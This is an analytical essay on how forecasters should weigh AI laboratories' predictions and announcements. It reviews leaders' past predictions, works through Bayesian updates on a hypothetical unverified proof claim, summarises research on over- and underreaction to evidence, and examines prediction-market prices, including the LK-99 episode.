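Other well-informed outsiders were also surprised. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Earlier in the year, the forecaster Benjamin Todd, who had only public evidence, had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was probably not helping researchers enough to accelerate progress greatly. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had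 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In this case, an outsider who simply believed the company would have come closer to METR's estimate than most experts did.

### Predictions by laboratory leaders

Laboratory leaders also make predictions about what AI will do by a certain date. Four of these had come due by December 2026.

| Prediction | Due | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest person | April 2026 at the latest | Nobody formally; outside tests still showed large gaps | Missed |
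| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Amodei, who said it was true at Anthropic | Missed for software in general |
| Sam Altman, June 2025: systems that can find novel insights | End of 2026 | Outside mathematicians | Met |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI | Met, by its own definition |

Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within a year, and within two years at most. He didn't name a test, but in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person on ARC-AGI-3's simple games, even with OpenAI's preferred settings. This result is hard to reconcile with any ordinary reading of Musk's prediction.

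In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. That autumn he said the 90% prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But he had not limited the original prediction to those companies, and most people took it to mean software in general.

No one has counted all the world's code, but public code gives a rough idea of how much AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of public commits, or saved changes, on the code-hosting site GitHub in mid-2026. AI's total share is higher, because other AI tools write code there too and some programmers paste in AI-written code without labelling it, but it would have to be twenty times Claude Code's share to reach 90%.

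Amodei's timing was too early even for Anthropic, by the company's stricter measure. In May 2026, fourteen months after his prediction, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, which is not clearly 90% and certainly not all of it. Still, a sceptic who expected in March 2025 that AI's share at Anthropic would stay small would have been much further off.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could figure out novel insights. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 satisfy any reasonable reading of this prediction. Even if the Navier–Stokes proof relied a good deal on earlier human work, its conclusion was new. Altman's prediction is the only one of the four that outsiders were able to confirm.

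OpenAI's research intern was a goal, not a forecast, and Altman warned when he announced it that the company might fail completely. A company also has more control over whether it meets a goal like this than over whether the world's programmers adopt AI. It can move staff to the project, or interpret a loose word such as "intern" generously when the deadline arrives. Meeting the goal is therefore weaker evidence of good forecasting than it looks.

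#### Predictions that slip

In 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years an AI could seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour's conversation. In early 2025 Anthropic said that AI might resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. The later statement doesn't show that the earlier prediction had failed, because conversing like an educated person is much easier than doing the work of a brilliant scientist. Some readers nevertheless saw the same promise with a later date, and critics sometimes accuse executives of keeping the breakthrough permanently two or three years away.

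A date can also slip for honest reasons. If a breakthrough has a one-in-three chance of arriving in any given year, the expected wait is three years, and it will still be three years if nothing has happened by next January. A long run of failures should worry a forecaster more. Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla, said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. If each claim had independently had a 50% chance of being right, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been about one in a thousand. A forecaster can give Musk's next such date very little weight, but shouldn't apply the same discount to dates from Altman or Amodei.

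Several important predictions are not yet due. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that an AI system would "more likely than not" be able to make a better version of itself without human help by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic predicted a country of geniuses "possibly" for 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly" for 2030, so nobody can fairly call that prediction wrong before 2030.

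### Forecasts by people outside the laboratories

People with no commercial stake in AI have often predicted breakthroughs too late, so forecasters might not do better by relying on them instead of insiders, even if insiders predict breakthroughs too early.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups put the probability of this happening by 2025 below 10%, and the superforecasters gave the lower estimate. AI systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, which gives a forecast below 10% a Brier score above 0.81.

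One surprise doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But both groups also underestimated AI's progress on other benchmarks in the tournament. These errors probably shared a cause, because the forecasts came just before ChatGPT and well before the models that reason at length. If so, they are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of unrelated errors would be.

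The institute saw a similar error in a later panel on biological risks. Between December 2024 and February 2025, it asked experts and superforecasters when an AI model would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to happen after 2030. Tests soon suggested that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025. These panel members knew about ChatGPT and had seen some of the reasoning models, so being unaware of those developments can't explain the error.

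Surveys of AI researchers can also produce inconsistent forecasts. In a large 2023 survey, researchers asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median date of 2047. Those asked when machines could fully automate every occupation gave 2116. The questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests many respondents had not thought through their answers. Respondents also predicted that AI would not be able to write simple Python programs until about 2025, though it probably already could.

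Metaculus users have erred in the same direction. Just before Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, they expected one in 2035. But outsiders don't always predict dates that are too late. Metaculus's median dates for general AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, which suggests that its users thought they had been too impressed by earlier announcements, though nobody can score either set of dates yet.

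*AI 2027* shows how much a verdict on a forecast can depend on when someone makes it. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published this detailed scenario of extremely rapid progress in April 2025. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that the quantities it could measure had moved at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. At that rate, two years of predicted progress would take three. Yet after METR's report in November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that AI's effect on research was several months ahead of the scenario. Both verdicts could be right, because the grading covered many measures and METR's report covered one company.

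### How much to discount insiders

When laboratory leaders' predictions were clearly wrong, they were too early, while the expert panels' were too late. Forecasters who discount a laboratory's dates and rely on an expert panel instead may therefore be trading one error for the opposite one. A forecast between the two would have been better for AI-written code, but not for the speed of research at Anthropic, where the company's own estimate was lower than METR's.

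Laboratories seem to have described their internal progress more reliably than they predicted how quickly it would spread. Anthropic's statement that its research had sped up by at least 1.5 times drew on measurements, and METR later largely confirmed it. Amodei's prediction about code could come true only if millions of programmers elsewhere changed how they worked, and he had no special knowledge of how fast they would do so. Forecasters can reasonably give more weight to a laboratory's account of its present models than to its predictions of when change will happen elsewhere, provided the account includes the method of measurement.

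The record is much too small to estimate the discount as a percentage. Two of the four predictions in the table came true. Even if those four were a random sample of all leaders' predictions, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. They aren't a random sample, and neither were the famous benchmark disputes. Someone who wanted to make the laboratories look better could replace Musk's prediction with a safer one and report three successes out of four.

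The two groups also answered different questions. Nobody asked the superforecasters of 2022 to predict how much code Claude would write, and the panels' errors on mathematics and virology don't show how they would have done on Amodei's question. The executives mostly gave no probabilities, and a leader who says that something "may" happen by 2026 can't receive a Brier score. Clark's prediction will be a little more useful, because "more likely than not" means at least 50%. But if he meant 51% and the prediction fails, forecasters will learn almost nothing about his judgement.

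Forecasters could build a better record by writing down leaders' predictions when they are made and fixing the test before the deadline. They could start with OpenAI's goal for March 2028. A fair test might use problems chosen by outside researchers and limit how often a person may step in. If OpenAI announces success without such a test, outsiders will again have to decide whether its system has become a researcher or the company has adopted an easier definition of "researcher".

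## Deciding how far to move a forecast

The records of past claims are too small to provide a general false-alarm rate, so forecasters have to estimate one for each announcement. Suppose a laboratory posts on social media that its newest model has proved a well-known conjecture in number theory, but doesn't publish the proof. A forecaster wants to know how likely it is that the model has a correct proof. The forecaster also has an open forecast on the broader question of whether AI systems will do most of the work behind the papers in a leading mathematics journal by the end of 2030.

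### The first estimate

The forecaster should first write down the prior, preferably using a forecast made before the announcement, because reading the announcement may change how they remember their earlier opinion. The prior here is the probability that this model already has a correct proof, which is lower than the probability that some AI system will find one by 2030. Suppose the prior is 10%.

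The next step is to list the other ways the same post could have come about. If the model has no correct proof, the forecaster can think of three:

| What happened instead | Chance that it happens and leads to the post |
|---|---|
| The proof contains a mistake that the laboratory's staff missed | 2% |
| The model proved an easier version of the conjecture, and the post blurs the difference | 2% |
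| An employee described a promising partial result as a full proof | 1% |

Together these give a false-alarm rate of 5%. The possibility that a solution was already in print adds almost nothing to that rate, because specialists have searched the literature on this conjecture for decades. The forecaster would have to allow for it with a more obscure problem, since GPT-5 found solutions already in print for the ten Erdős problems.

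The forecaster also needs the chance that the laboratory would publish the post if the proof were correct. This chance is below 100%, because the laboratory might wait for outside experts to read the proof, or its lawyers might object to an announcement during a share sale. Suppose the chance is 60%.

Dividing 60 by 5 gives a likelihood ratio of 12. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the new odds are 12 to 9, or a probability of 57%. The post is strong evidence, but the forecaster started out thinking the model was nine times more likely to lack a proof than to have one. A forecaster who forgot the prior and treated the ratio of 12 as the odds would get 92%.

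### The input that matters most

All three inputs are guesses, so the forecaster should give each a range and see how much the answer changes. In this table, one input changes at a time and the other two keep their original values.

| Input | Range | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% to 20% | 39% to 75% |
| Chance of the post if the proof is correct | 40% to 80% | 47% to 64% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% to 20% | 77% to 25% |

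The false-alarm rate deserves the most effort. The chance of the post if the proof is correct can't be twice the forecaster's estimate, because that would exceed 100%, but the 5% estimate of the false-alarm rate could easily be wrong by a factor of four. If the rate is really 20%, the likelihood ratio is only 3 and the updated forecast is 25%.

A rate of 20% might be realistic if the laboratory lets employees post before anyone has checked their work, or if the model made many attempts at the conjecture. If the laboratory had released Lean code with the post, the rate would be far below 5%.

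A forecaster who thinks rates of 5% and 20% are equally likely should average the two rates, as with an unknown number of tests, and not the probabilities they produce. The average rate of 12.5% gives a probability of 35%, while averaging the two probabilities would give 41%.

#### When the laboratory vouches for itself

Suppose the laboratory adds that its internal reviewers would approve only one false claim in a thousand. If the forecaster fully accepts this, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% and the probability of a correct proof rises to 99%. But the forecaster is only 75% confident that the review works as described, and thinks the rate is 20% if it doesn't. The combined rate is 75% of 0.1% plus 25% of 20%, or about 5%. Nearly all of that comes from the 25% chance that the description is wrong, so a claim of one error in a million would barely lower it.

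In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) analyse readers who mix a source's stated probabilities with those of another explanation. Readers who trust the source completely consider only the ratio between the two stated probabilities. If they have doubts, they also consider how rare the message should be, because an improbable message is a reason to suspect the source. Noor and Yang give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, a request so unusual that the recipient suspects a scam.

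The post should also lower the forecaster's confidence in the laboratory's review from 75% to 43%, because the laboratory had about a 6% chance of making this post if its review works as described and about a 24% chance if it doesn't. If the proof turns out to be correct, that confidence should return to 75%, because laboratories with good and bad reviewers are equally likely to announce a correct proof. If the proof is wrong, confidence should fall below 2%, and the forecaster should assume a false-alarm rate of almost 20% for the laboratory's next claim.

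### Planning the next update

The laboratory now promises to publish a full written proof within four weeks. The forecaster should decide in advance what it would mean if the proof did or didn't appear by then.

If the model has a correct proof, the forecaster thinks the laboratory is 80% likely to meet the deadline. If it doesn't, the laboratory could produce a full written proof only if its staff missed a mistake, which is the first explanation in the earlier table. Such mistakes account for 40% of the false alarms, and the forecaster expects a quarter of them to go unnoticed when the proof is written out in full. The chance of publication without a correct proof is therefore 25% of 40%, or 10%.

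| After four weeks | Chance if the proof is correct | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory has published | 80% | 10% | 8 | 91% |
| It has not published | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 23% |

Forecasters have to estimate the chances of publication for a laboratory that has already made the announcement. It is irrelevant here that a laboratory that hasn't claimed anything would be much less likely to publish a proof in the next four weeks.

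By the conservation of expected evidence, the forecasts that would follow the two possible results, weighted by the chance of each result, must average to the present forecast. The chance of publication is 80% of 57% plus 10% of 43%, or about 50%. The forecast would be 91% after publication and 23% without it, and the average of these is 57%. If the average were higher, the forecaster would be expecting to become more confident and should already have raised the forecast. The same applies to anyone who says "I'm at 57%, but I'm sure the proof will convince me."

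The forecast should also fall gradually from 57% to 23% over the four weeks if nothing is published. If any publication is equally likely to come on any day in that period, the probability should be 52% after one week of silence, 46% after two and 37% after three. Writing these figures down in advance makes it harder for a forecaster to excuse each week's delay.

Publication would still leave a 9% chance that the proof is wrong. The forecaster can plan for the experts' verdict in the same way. If the experts would approve 95% of correct proofs within two months but only 10% of incorrect ones, their approval would raise the probability that the proof is correct from 91% to 99%.

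### Carrying the result to a broader question

The forecaster still has to update the forecast about mathematics journals. A correct proof would make it more likely that AI will do most of the work by 2030, but wouldn't guarantee it, since proving one conjecture is a small part of what mathematicians do. Suppose the forecaster puts the probability at 50% if the model has a correct proof and 30% if it doesn't. The forecast is then the average of 50% and 30%, weighted by the probability of each case:

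| Stage | Probability that the proof is correct | Forecast on the broader question |
|---|---|---|
| Before the post | 10% | 32% |
| After the post | 57% | 41% |
| The laboratory publishes a proof | 91% | 48% |
| Four weeks pass without one | 23% | 35% |

The post raised the first probability by 47 percentage points but the second, for the broader question, by only 9. The second moves about a fifth as far because the two answers to the broader question differ by 20 points. Even certainty that the proof is correct couldn't raise the second probability above 50%.

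The first row is a check on the forecaster's consistency. If the prior probability of a proof is 10%, and the forecast is 50% with a proof and 30% without one, the forecast before the post should have been 32%. If the forecast on record was 45%, the forecaster would have to revise one of those numbers before using them.

This method assumes that the post affects the forecast on the broader question only by changing the probability that the proof is correct. If the laboratory also announced that it was offering the model free to every mathematics department, that would be separate evidence about 2030 and need its own update.

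People seem to make different mistakes at the two steps. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave participants the same information and asked about either the underlying state of affairs or future outcomes. Participants adjusted their beliefs too little when judging the state and too much when forecasting outcomes. A forecaster who made both mistakes might put the probability that the proof is correct at only 40%, yet raise the forecast for 2030 to 55%, which would be too high even if the proof were certain to be correct.

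### News that a trend had already predicted

Some true and impressive announcements should hardly change a forecast, because the forecaster already expected results like them. Suppose the best score on a benchmark has risen by about ten points in each of the last three years, and a laboratory announces a new record after another ten-point gain. Before the announcement, a forecaster thought there was a 20% probability that progress had started to speed up. If the gain was 95% likely if progress had sped up and 90% likely if it had not, the likelihood ratio is 1.06 and the probability rises to 21%.

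When people expect good news, its absence is much more informative than its arrival. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance and is 90% sure that the laboratory will announce a record this year. If a year without a record would lower the forecast to 22%, a record can raise it only to 42%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 40%.

Forecasters who expected different rates of progress can also reasonably move in opposite directions after the same announcement. Two people forecasting whether AI will reach some goal by 2030 might agree that the chance is 5% if progress is slow, 30% if it is steady and 80% if it is fast. They might also agree that a ten-point gain this year was 60% likely with steady progress but only 10% likely with slow or fast progress.

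| Forecaster | Slow | Steady | Fast | Forecast before the gain | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 26% |
| Optimistic | 10% | 30% | 60% | 58% | 41% |

The same announced gain can be more than a cautious forecaster expected and less than an optimist expected, so the two should move their forecasts in opposite directions. A forecaster who predicted an explosion in AI progress should become less confident of it after a year of ordinary progress, even if every laboratory set a record. Forecasters can tell which way to move only if they write down the score they expect before the announcement.

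### Ten reports of one claim

Within a day of the laboratory's post, the forecaster may have seen ten news articles about it, a clip of the chief executive repeating it and a hundred excited replies. If all these people learned of the proof from the post, their statements add almost no evidence that it is correct. Journalists would have written the same articles whether or not the proof was correct, so the likelihood ratio for the articles is 1. A rise in a market price also adds almost no evidence if the traders had read only the post.

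Double counting can cause large errors. If the forecaster counted the post and one article about it as two separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 12, the probability would rise to 94%, which is higher than the 91% the forecaster should reach after seeing a full written proof. Counting a second article the same way would take it above 99%.

When more people endorse a laboratory's claim, the forecaster can ask what each of them knows that the laboratory's post didn't contain. A mathematician who has read the proof and found no mistake has new information, even if only one newspaper quotes her. A second employee of the laboratory may have very little, since colleagues tend to rely on the same internal review.

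Forecasters should treat some confirmations as new evidence. If three mathematicians checked the proof separately and each confirmation had a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 27, provided their mistakes were independent. People tend to give too little weight to several independent pieces of evidence, according to experiments in which they drew cards from a deck.

### Weak and strong evidence

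*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports those experiments. In the main version, a computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability. The 500 participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained, saw one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the probability that the deck was green. More accurate answers improved their chance of a bonus. The economists varied the mix of cards to test 16 strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios from about 1.02 to 20.

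Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but people moved too far on weak evidence and not far enough on strong evidence. They treated the very weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. The mistake changed direction at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If the strength *S* of the evidence is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, participants acted on average as if the strength were:

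perceived strength = 0.88 × *S*^0.76

Applying this formula to a forecaster who starts at 10% gives:

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct probability | Their probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 25% | 22% |
| 12 | 5.8 | 57% | 39% |

Small errors like the one in the top row add up. After ten separate pieces of such evidence, all pointing the same way, the forecaster should be at 22% but would be at 33%.

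The table extrapolates somewhat from the results, because participants in the main experiment always started at 50%. In a follow-up, some started at 25% or 33%, and the pattern was the same. They also gave slightly too little weight to their starting probabilities, a mistake known as base-rate neglect.

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because people usually know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they treat all evidence as closer to medium strength than it is. The explanation doesn't cover evidence that people ignore completely, or whose direction they can't work out. The economists would expect people to react too little in the second case, which may be common with very technical announcements.

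People also bought too much weak evidence and too little strong evidence. In a working-paper version of the study, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three cards before answering. When each card had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, none was worth its price, but most people bought at least one. When the ratio was about 2.7, all three were worth buying, but 81% of people bought fewer. Forecasters might make a similar mistake by reading every article about a laboratory's post without emailing a mathematician who could check the proof.

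With practice over twelve rounds, participants became less likely to overrate weak evidence or underrate strong evidence. Those who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking also made smaller errors of both kinds.

Card games are artificial, so the economists also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning before and after a shot. The fans overreacted in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted in the fourth, when a basket near the end of a close game is strong evidence. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also predicts overreaction when a situation is complex and the evidence is noisy, as is the case with most AI news.

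#### A test forecasters can run on themselves

Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment of a real game or a real AI forecast. Augenblick and colleagues avoided this problem with a rule that holds for anyone who updates correctly, whatever the evidence. On average, a forecast's movement should equal the fall in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast.

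The planned update on the conjecture follows this rule. The forecast is 57%, so its uncertainty is 0.245. The uncertainty will fall to 0.078 if the laboratory publishes and to 0.176 if it doesn't, so the average fall is 0.118. The forecast will move by about 34.3 percentage points in either case, and 0.343 squared is also about 0.118.

When the economists applied the test to more than five million sports bets and about twenty years of options on the S&P 500 share index, they found that prices moved too much early and too little near the end. In the options data, the excess movement lasted until roughly ten trading days before expiry. These were market prices, not individuals' beliefs, and a share index isn't much like an AI laboratory. But many AI questions have years to run, and most of the news about them is weak evidence, so forecasters should worry more about overreacting to it than underreacting.

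They can check their own records in the same way. A question that starts at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16, so the total movement of its forecast should average 0.16 by the time it resolves. Raising the forecast by 20 points after an announcement and lowering it again when the excitement fades adds 0.08. Doing that twice adds 0.16 before the question has resolved. One forecast with too much movement proves little, since events sometimes justify large swings, but if total movement is too high across fifty questions, the forecaster is overreacting.

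### Small steps and large ones

Good forecasters usually change their forecasts in small steps. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people in a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics that ended in 2015. Participants answered 481 questions and could change their forecasts at any time. The researchers grouped them by whether they made more or fewer forecasts per question than the typical participant, and by whether their average change was above or below 19 percentage points. They then compared the groups' accuracy on a separate set of questions.

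| Updates | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.146 |
| Large and frequent | 0.187 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.197 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.216 |

The study's Brier scores are on a scale twice the one used here, so the table shows them halved. After they were selected, the tournament's superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed them by an average of 11 points. Most other people made about two.

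The study found evidence against forecasters limiting the size of their updates. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with each change 30% smaller, accuracy worsened by up to 4%. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger updates, and 25% with smaller ones.

People who made small updates did well mainly because their first forecasts were good, so they had less to correct. How often people updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters an hour's training in using base rates and combining sources, which made their updates about 12% smaller and their forecasts more accurate. A forecaster who wants to make smaller updates should therefore try to improve the first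 forecast.

Atanasov and colleagues also applied the test that compares movement with uncertainty. By that measure, participants moved their forecasts too much on average, and only those who made small updates moved them by about the right amount. This seems to contradict the finding that most people should have moved further. The two findings could both be true if participants overreacted to minor news and underreacted to important news, as in the card experiment, but the tournament data can't confirm this.

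The tournament's questions typically stayed open for about three months, and much of the news about them was subtle. The researchers warn that their results may not apply where news comes in a few very informative steps, as in clinical drug trials. A verified proof is also news of this kind, so moving from 10% to 57% in a day on the conjecture is right if the likelihoods are right, and a forecaster with a rule against moving more than 11 points would be badly wrong. But a forecaster who has to make jumps that large every month probably has poor priors.

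### The two rules on the invented case

A forecaster who ignores what laboratories say about themselves would stay at 10% after the post, while one who assumes that insiders know best would go to nearly 100%. The correct probability depends on the false-alarm rate, and so does the accuracy lost by following either rule. The last two columns show this loss as the increase in expected Brier score compared with giving the correct probability.

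| False-alarm rate | Correct probability | Cost of staying at 10% | Cost of going to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 87% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 57% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 14% | 0.00 | 0.73 |

Ignoring the post is nearly right if the laboratory would often have made it even without a correct proof, and believing it is nearly right if the laboratory could hardly have made it without one, for example because it released Lean code with the post. The two rules do equally badly at a false-alarm rate of about 5.5%. The forecaster's estimate is very close to that, so both rules are poor in this case.

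On the broader question, both rules do much less harm. The correct forecast is 41%, while the sceptic stays at 32% and the believer goes to 50%. Each error adds less than 0.01 to the expected score. If the false-alarm rate is 20%, the correct forecast is 35% and the sceptic is only three points too low. The less a question depends on whether the claim is true, the safer it is to ignore the announcement.

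A sceptic can also reasonably wait if a proper check is coming soon, but has to count the announcement in the end. The chance of both a post and a published proof is 48% if the proof is correct (80% of 60%) and 0.5% if it is not (10% of 5%). That likelihood ratio of 96 raises the sceptic's forecast from 10% to 91% in one step, the same answer that the forecaster reached in two steps. A sceptic who never counted the post, and used only the ratio of 8 for publication, would stop at 47%.

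A sceptic who waits stays at 10% for four weeks when the evidence supports a much higher number. Those weeks count toward the score on a site that scores forecasts every day. If the question closes before the laboratory's deadline, the sceptic has to choose a probability from the post alone, without seeing the proof.

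## How prediction-market prices respond to announcements

A prediction market's price may move during the few hours a forecaster spends estimating a false-alarm rate. The new price could reflect traders who know more than the forecaster, or a few excited people betting a few hundred dollars. The amount of money that moved the price can help the forecaster tell which, as can whether other traders have had the chance and the incentive to push it back.

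### How little it takes to move a price

A large purchase on an exchange raises the price by using up the cheapest offers first. Suppose the best bid for an AI contract is 20 cents, and sellers are offering 100 contracts at 22 cents, 200 at 25, 300 at 30 and 400 at 45. Polymarket would display a 21% chance, the midpoint between 20 and 22. If someone bought all 1,000 contracts for $342, the gap between the best bid and the next offer would exceed 10 cents, so Polymarket would display the last traded price, 45%. The displayed chance would more than double, although the best bid would still be 20 cents.

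Past trading volume is a poor guide to this risk. In a May 2026 copy of Polymarket's OpenAI page, one contract had $254,000 of past trading but only $991 of liquidity (orders that a new trader could trade against). Another contract, for betting on which company's AI would first reach a certain Chatbot Arena score, had a fifth of the past trading but 25 times the liquidity.

Prediction-market sites can display a percentage before anyone has traded. The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, a contract opened on whether Tristan Buckmaster, the mathematician who accused the company of adopting his method, would sue it. A copy of Polymarket's *Tristan Buckmaster sues OpenAI by...?* (2026) shows a 49% chance by 30 September and the same chance by 31 December, with $0 traded. Taken literally, the equal figures imply that there was no chance of him first suing between October and December.

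A displayed price may be older than the news. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) collected Kalshi's prices for inflation contracts at fixed times before each official release. The latest available prices were on average about six hours old. If an AI contract trades as rarely, its price an hour after an announcement may reflect only what traders thought before it.

### Why a wrong price can last

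Traders don't always correct a price they know is wrong. Suppose a contract costs 8 cents and settles in two years, and a trader is sure the event has a 3% chance of happening. Buying No costs 92 cents and returns 97 cents on average, a gain of 5.4% over two years, or about 2.7% a year. If a savings account pays 4%, the trader earns more by keeping the money there. Fees reduce the gain further, and the trader still has a 3% chance of losing the whole 92 cents. An exchange can reduce the loss of interest by paying interest on open positions, but the fees and the risk remain. A forum comment, *just saying that prediction markets are not perfectly efficient*, makes the general point that traders as a group lose money after fees and the interest they could have earned elsewhere.

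Contracts on dramatic breakthroughs by a distant date can cost too much. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people overpay more for longshots when a contract has longer to run. It also cites an experiment on Manifold in which researchers placed random trades and found that prices were still distorted weeks later, especially in markets with few traders.

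A wrong price near 50 cents is much more profitable to correct. If a Yes contract costs 45 cents and its true chance of paying out is 10%, a No contract costs 55 cents and is worth 90 cents on average, an expected gain of 64%. Large mistakes like this should therefore disappear faster, unless most people with money in the market share them.

### A minute-by-minute test

To know whether a price moved far enough, researchers need a good estimate of how far it should have moved. Nobody has such an estimate for AI announcements, but researchers can come close to one for basketball. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) combines Kalshi's prices for 1,438 NBA games between April 2025 and May 2026 with a timed record of every play, giving about 410,000 observations, one for each minute of each contract.

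For comparison, the economists built a statistical model that estimated each team's chance of winning from the price before the game, the score, the time left and recent scoring. The model didn't use the live price, and they fitted it to other games before applying it to a given one.

Prices nearly always moved in the right direction. When a team made a three-point shot, for example, its price rose by an average of 3.7 cents within the minute. But when the benchmark rose by 10 percentage points, the price rose by only about 6.4 cents in the same minute. Part of the remaining rise came later. The table shows what happened after the benchmark's change and the price's change differed by 10 points.

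| Time after the gap | Further change in price | Further change in price, less the benchmark's own later change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 5 minutes | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
| 15 minutes | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |

A 10-point change in the benchmark typically leaves a gap of 3.6 points, so the price should drift by about another 0.7 points over the next five minutes. Angelini and De Angelis consider the last column the stronger test because it allows for later events in the game. But it may exaggerate the correction, because a random error in the benchmark would look like a gap that closes when the error disappears.

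The live price and the benchmark were also equally accurate, each with a Brier score of 0.164. Traders may have known things that the model didn't, such as whether a player was limping, so some of the apparent underreaction could be good judgement. However, the response stayed between 0.64 and 0.70 of the benchmark's change when the economists tried other models, and was about 0.66 when they kept only contracts with narrow spreads and recent trades.

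The shortfall was larger when trading was thin. Traders in busy markets adjusted fairly quickly to eye-catching events such as a change of lead, but the same events left larger gaps in thin markets, and those gaps closed no faster afterwards. A trader who traded on the gaps, buying at the offer price and selling at the bid, would have lost about 1.2 cents per contract on average.

Studies of other sports differ on how common underreaction is. Angelini and De Angelis cite Croxson and Reade (2014), who found that betting prices adjusted quickly and fully to football goals scored just before half-time.

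AI contracts resemble these games most when an announcement has an obvious meaning, as when the maintainers of Lean certify a proof. If such a contract trades thinly, the first jump may be too small, and a forecaster can reasonably expect the price to drift further in the same direction. Dividing every jump by 0.64 would be a mistake, though, because traders understand a basketball score at once but may take weeks to judge a laboratory's claim, and the price may overshoot in the meantime.

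### The rise and fall of LK-99

In July 2023, researchers in South Korea posted papers claiming that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, and all confirmed ones need extreme cold or enormous pressure. The claim was not about AI, but it attracted heavy betting and has since been settled, so its market prices show a complete rise and fall.

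| Date | Chance that LK-99 works, according to prices |
|---|---|
| Peak, about the start of August 2023 | 40s on Manifold; 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi |
| 9 August 2023 | About 10% on Manifold and Polymarket |
| 29 August 2023 | 5% on Manifold |
| Around the end of 2024 | About 1% on Manifold |
| 2 January 2025 | Manifold's market resolved No |

The peaks come from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), and the figure for 9 August comes from Scene Wiki's *LK-99*, which collects the blog's comments. The later prices come from Manifold's *Will there be a popular market on a new claimed superconductor* (2023) and from comments beneath the main market. These sources don't give a price for every day, but a researcher could reconstruct the full price history from Manifold's public order records.

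Prices fell when other laboratories found an ordinary explanation. The samples contained a copper sulphide impurity whose resistance drops sharply when its structure changes at a certain temperature, which can look like superconductivity. Going from 45% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 7 against the claim, which is reasonable for such a finding and easier to defend than the earlier rise.

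Astral Codex Ten argued that the markets had "tracked the level of media hype, not the level of expert opinion". The blogger's best physicist friends had been sceptical all along. On Manifold, the largest bets on No came from the site's most successful traders and a well-known superforecaster, while those on Yes came from people without a comparable record. Prices on real-money markets went at least as high, so Manifold's use of play money doesn't explain the high prices.

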